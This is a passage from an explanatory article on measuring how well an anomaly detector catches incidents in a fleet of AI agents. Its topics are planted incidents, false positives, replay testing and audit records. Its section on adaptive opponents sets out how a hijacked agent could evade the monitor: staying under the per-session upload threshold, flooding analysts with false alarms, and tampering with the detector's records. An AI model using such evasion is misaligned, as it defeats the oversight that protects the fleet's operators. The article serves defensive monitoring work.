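The greater weakness is that planted incidents represent only what the testers imagined. Perhaps 160 of the 200 were runaway loops and the detector caught 128 of them (80%), while the other 40 were data leaks and it caught 12 (30%). Its overall rate in the test is 70%, but if real incidents are half loops and half leaks, its real detection rate is 55%. The team should therefore report a rate for each type of incident, though the test can't provide one for attacks that nobody thought of.

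A method from NIST, the US standards agency, keeps harmless traffic constant and varies the synthetic attacks. The fleet's team could do the same with simulated leaks of different sizes and speeds to find where the detector begins to miss them. A result such as "catches most uploads above 50 MB" depends less on the testers' choice of cases than a single percentage of leaks caught does.

If the analysts don't know which incidents are planted, the test also measures their judgment. If 70% of real incidents raise an alarm and analysts recognise 83% of those, the team would stop only 58%. This figure may be too high, because the planted incidents raise the share of alarms that look real from 1.7% to about 6%, which could make analysts more attentive than usual. The team also has to keep planted sessions out of the calibration data and the base rate estimate.

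### Incidents that other people report

Users, customers and outside researchers sometimes notice incidents on their own. The share of these that the detector had already flagged is another estimate of the detection rate. Suppose people report 30 of the fleet's 120 bad sessions in 60 days, and the detector had already flagged 24 of those 30. The estimate is 80%, with an interval of about 63% to 90%.

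The true rate in this example is 70%. The estimate is too high because, as with OpenAI's employee reports, people overlook the less conspicuous incidents. Stopping incidents early biases the estimate in the other direction. If analysts had stopped half of the 24 flagged incidents before anyone noticed them, people would have reported only 18, of which the detector had flagged 12. The estimate would then be 67%, which is close to the true rate only because the two biases happen to roughly cancel.

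Reports can also arrive weeks late, as in the Medicare case, so the most recent weeks will look better than they were. The revised version of Anjum's proposal, *Evaluation Methodology for Network Anomaly Detection*, adds that an alarm raised after a user's report is effectively a miss, because the report started the investigation. It recommends stating the share of incidents the detector catches within a chosen time.

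No single method gives a reliable detection rate for the fleet. Planting incidents is the most practical way to measure detection regularly, while reported incidents and samples of unflagged sessions can reveal types of attack that testers should add to the planted set.

### Two meanings of a false positive

Anjum's Internet-Draft is one person's proposal, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The August 2026 version distinguishes two meanings of "false positive". In daily operation, it means an alarm on activity that an investigation found to be harmless, while in a test on recorded data it means an alarm on a unit that had been labelled harmless before the test.

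An analyst's verdict and a test set's label can disagree about the same alarm. If an analyst wrongly dismisses a real data leak, the team's log will contain a false positive, while a correctly labelled test set would show a true positive. If analysts recognise 83% of real incidents, the precision calculated from the fleet's investigations would be 1.4% instead of 1.7%. Test set labels can also be wrong. If a team labels every session from a quiet week as harmless, a detector that finds a hidden incident in that week will appear to have raised a false alarm.

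Anjum expects the two definitions to converge as a team adds the results of investigations to its labelled data. This seems right for alarms, but investigating alarms adds no labels for incidents the detector missed. In his September revision, Anjum acknowledges this gap and doesn't accept results from live alarms alone as evidence that a detector is ready for use.

### Replaying recorded traffic

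After changing its detector, a team can compare the old and new versions by running both on the same recorded sessions. Comparing alarms from the week before the change with those from the week after would mix the effect of the change with differences in traffic. Anjum also warns against comparing an old result with a new one after the labelled set has grown. Both versions have to run on the current set.

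A replay should compare individual incidents as well as totals. Suppose the old version finds 140 of the 200 planted incidents and the new version finds 146. The new version may have caught 20 that the old one missed and missed 14 that the old one caught. In that case, if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. The 14 newly missed incidents may also include the most damaging type.

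Updating a detector can make it lose earlier detections. *STRAL* (2026) replayed security alerts through detectors that kept learning from new labels. On one dataset, its updated detector gained 3,000 detections but lost 2,328 that the original had made. On a larger stream, a more cautious version accepted only one of 511 proposed updates. That update lost no earlier detections, but the process needed 25,550 labels instead of 2,000.

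*Network Anomaly Detection Framework* (Graf, 2026), an IETF working-group draft, recommends keeping the data that led to each alarm so that engineers can rerun the detection. That data is enough to test a stricter threshold, but to test a looser one, the team also needs sessions that raised no alarm. Storing the scores of all 200,000 sessions takes less than 2 MB a day at eight bytes each. Keeping full traffic records for a random sample of sessions would also let the team test a new scoring method.

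Recorded traffic can't show how a new model would behave or how an agent would react to a block. To test a new model, the team has to rerun the same tasks with it and record the new traffic.

### Symptoms and remedies

Between full tests, changes in the alarms can point to a problem.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms jump after a model or tool update | Harmless sessions score higher, as in the tests with unfamiliar tools, or the new model misbehaves | Read some of the highest-scoring sessions, then recalibrate by task type and repeat the planted incidents |
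| Alarms fall to zero | A broken sensor or log feed, traffic on a new route, or a wrong setting | Count the sessions that received a score, then plant an incident that should raise an alarm |
| Precision falls while the false-positive rate holds | Fewer incidents, or a lower detection rate | Plant incidents to find out which, and leave the threshold alone if only the base rate fell |
| One agent causes most alarms | A new legitimate job, a fault or a continuing incident | Investigate that agent first, and if the job is harmless, adjust the baseline for that type of job |
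| Analysts close alarms faster than they can read them | Too many alarms, or distrust of the detector | Group and rank alarms, raise the threshold if necessary, and plant incidents among the alarms |

Recalibrating immediately after an update is risky, because any new misbehaviour would become part of the normal data.

The threshold determines how long a period without alarms must last before it is suspicious. At threshold C, the fleet gets about 3.4 alarms an hour. If alarms arrive independently and at an even rate, about one three-hour period in 25,000 would have none by chance. At threshold A, with 2.6 alarms a day, about one day in 13 would have none.

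Falling precision takes longer to notice. If half of the true alarms disappeared, the fleet would get about five a week instead of ten. But even if nothing had changed, about 7% of weeks would have five or fewer. Over a month, a drop from 42 true alarms to 21 is very unlikely to be chance, but it could mean either that the detector got worse or that the agents got safer.

An agent that triggers many false alarms shouldn't simply get an exemption, because if someone later hijacked it, the detector would miss every incident the agent caused.

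### Opponents who adapt

An attacker who learns the threshold can try to stay below it. If the fleet's detector allows uploads of up to 60 MB per session, a hijacked agent with 20 sessions a day could send 1.2 GB a day without triggering an alarm. A second limit on each agent's daily or weekly total would reduce that total. The team should also work out how much damage an attacker could do while staying below each threshold.

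Keeping the threshold secret helps only until someone discovers it. Arp and colleagues recommend testing a detector against attackers who know how it works and look for its weaknesses. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still includes the ten mistakes they describe in its guidance and cites a decade of research on building such tests. Reviewing a small random sample of unflagged sessions rarely finds missed attacks, but an attacker can't avoid being sampled by staying below the threshold.

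An attacker may also hide a real alarm among false ones. If an attacker caused 1,000 extra alarms in a day and the fleet's analysts read 96 alarms at random, the share of incidents they reviewed would fall from 70% to about 6%. Automatically raising the threshold to stay within the alarm budget would help the attacker, because the real incident might then no longer trigger an alarm.

Grouping alarms by agent is a better response. Graf recommends updating an existing alarm while a problem continues instead of sending new ones. If 1,000 alarms came from five agents, the analysts would have five extra cases to read, starting with the highest-scoring session in each. They should also treat the sudden increase as a possible incident. Graf warns that tampering with stored data can suppress real alarms or create false ones, so agents should not have write access to the records the detector uses.

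### What to record

A count of hits and false alarms isn't enough for an outsider to judge a threshold. Graf describes a trial at the Swiss telecommunications company Swisscom, which began in December 2022 with 16 network services. It recorded 20 service disruptions and 52 false positives. The breakdown of disruptions by how many measures recognised them adds up to only 19, so the detector may have missed one. If it caught 19 or 20, about 27% of its alarms were real. But an outsider would also need the total number of verdicts to calculate the false-positive rate, and a search for missed disruptions to know the detection rate.

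The table gives a record that the fleet's team could publish or show to an auditor. All the entries are invented.

| Fact to record | Entry for the example fleet |
|---|---|
| Unit of count | One agent session, 200,000 a day |
| Detector and threshold | Version, score at which it raises an alarm, date set and person responsible |
| Reason for the threshold | Most incidents caught within a budget of 96 alarms a day |
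| Calibration data | 2.8 million sessions from two named weeks, with known incidents and planted sessions removed |
| False-positive rate | 0.0004, measured on later days that the team did not use for calibration |
| Detection rate | 70% (63% to 76%) on 200 planted incidents: 80% for runaway loops, 30% for data leaks |
| Timeliness | 60% of planted incidents flagged within 10 minutes |
| Assumed base rate | 1 in 100,000, with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 |
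| Expected precision | 1.7%, with a range from 15% to 0.17% |
| Assumed costs | $25 per investigation and $50,000 per miss |
| Known gaps | Fraudulent payments through the usual service, and attacks unlike the planted ones |
| Changes since calibration | Dates of new models and tools, and results of the last replay |
| Next review | A fixed date, or the next model or tool update if that comes first |

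An outsider who disagrees with an assumption can use this record to recalculate the result. For example, an auditor who thinks half of the fleet's incidents are data leaks would lower the estimated detection rate to 55% and the estimated true alarms from 1.4 to 1.1 a day.
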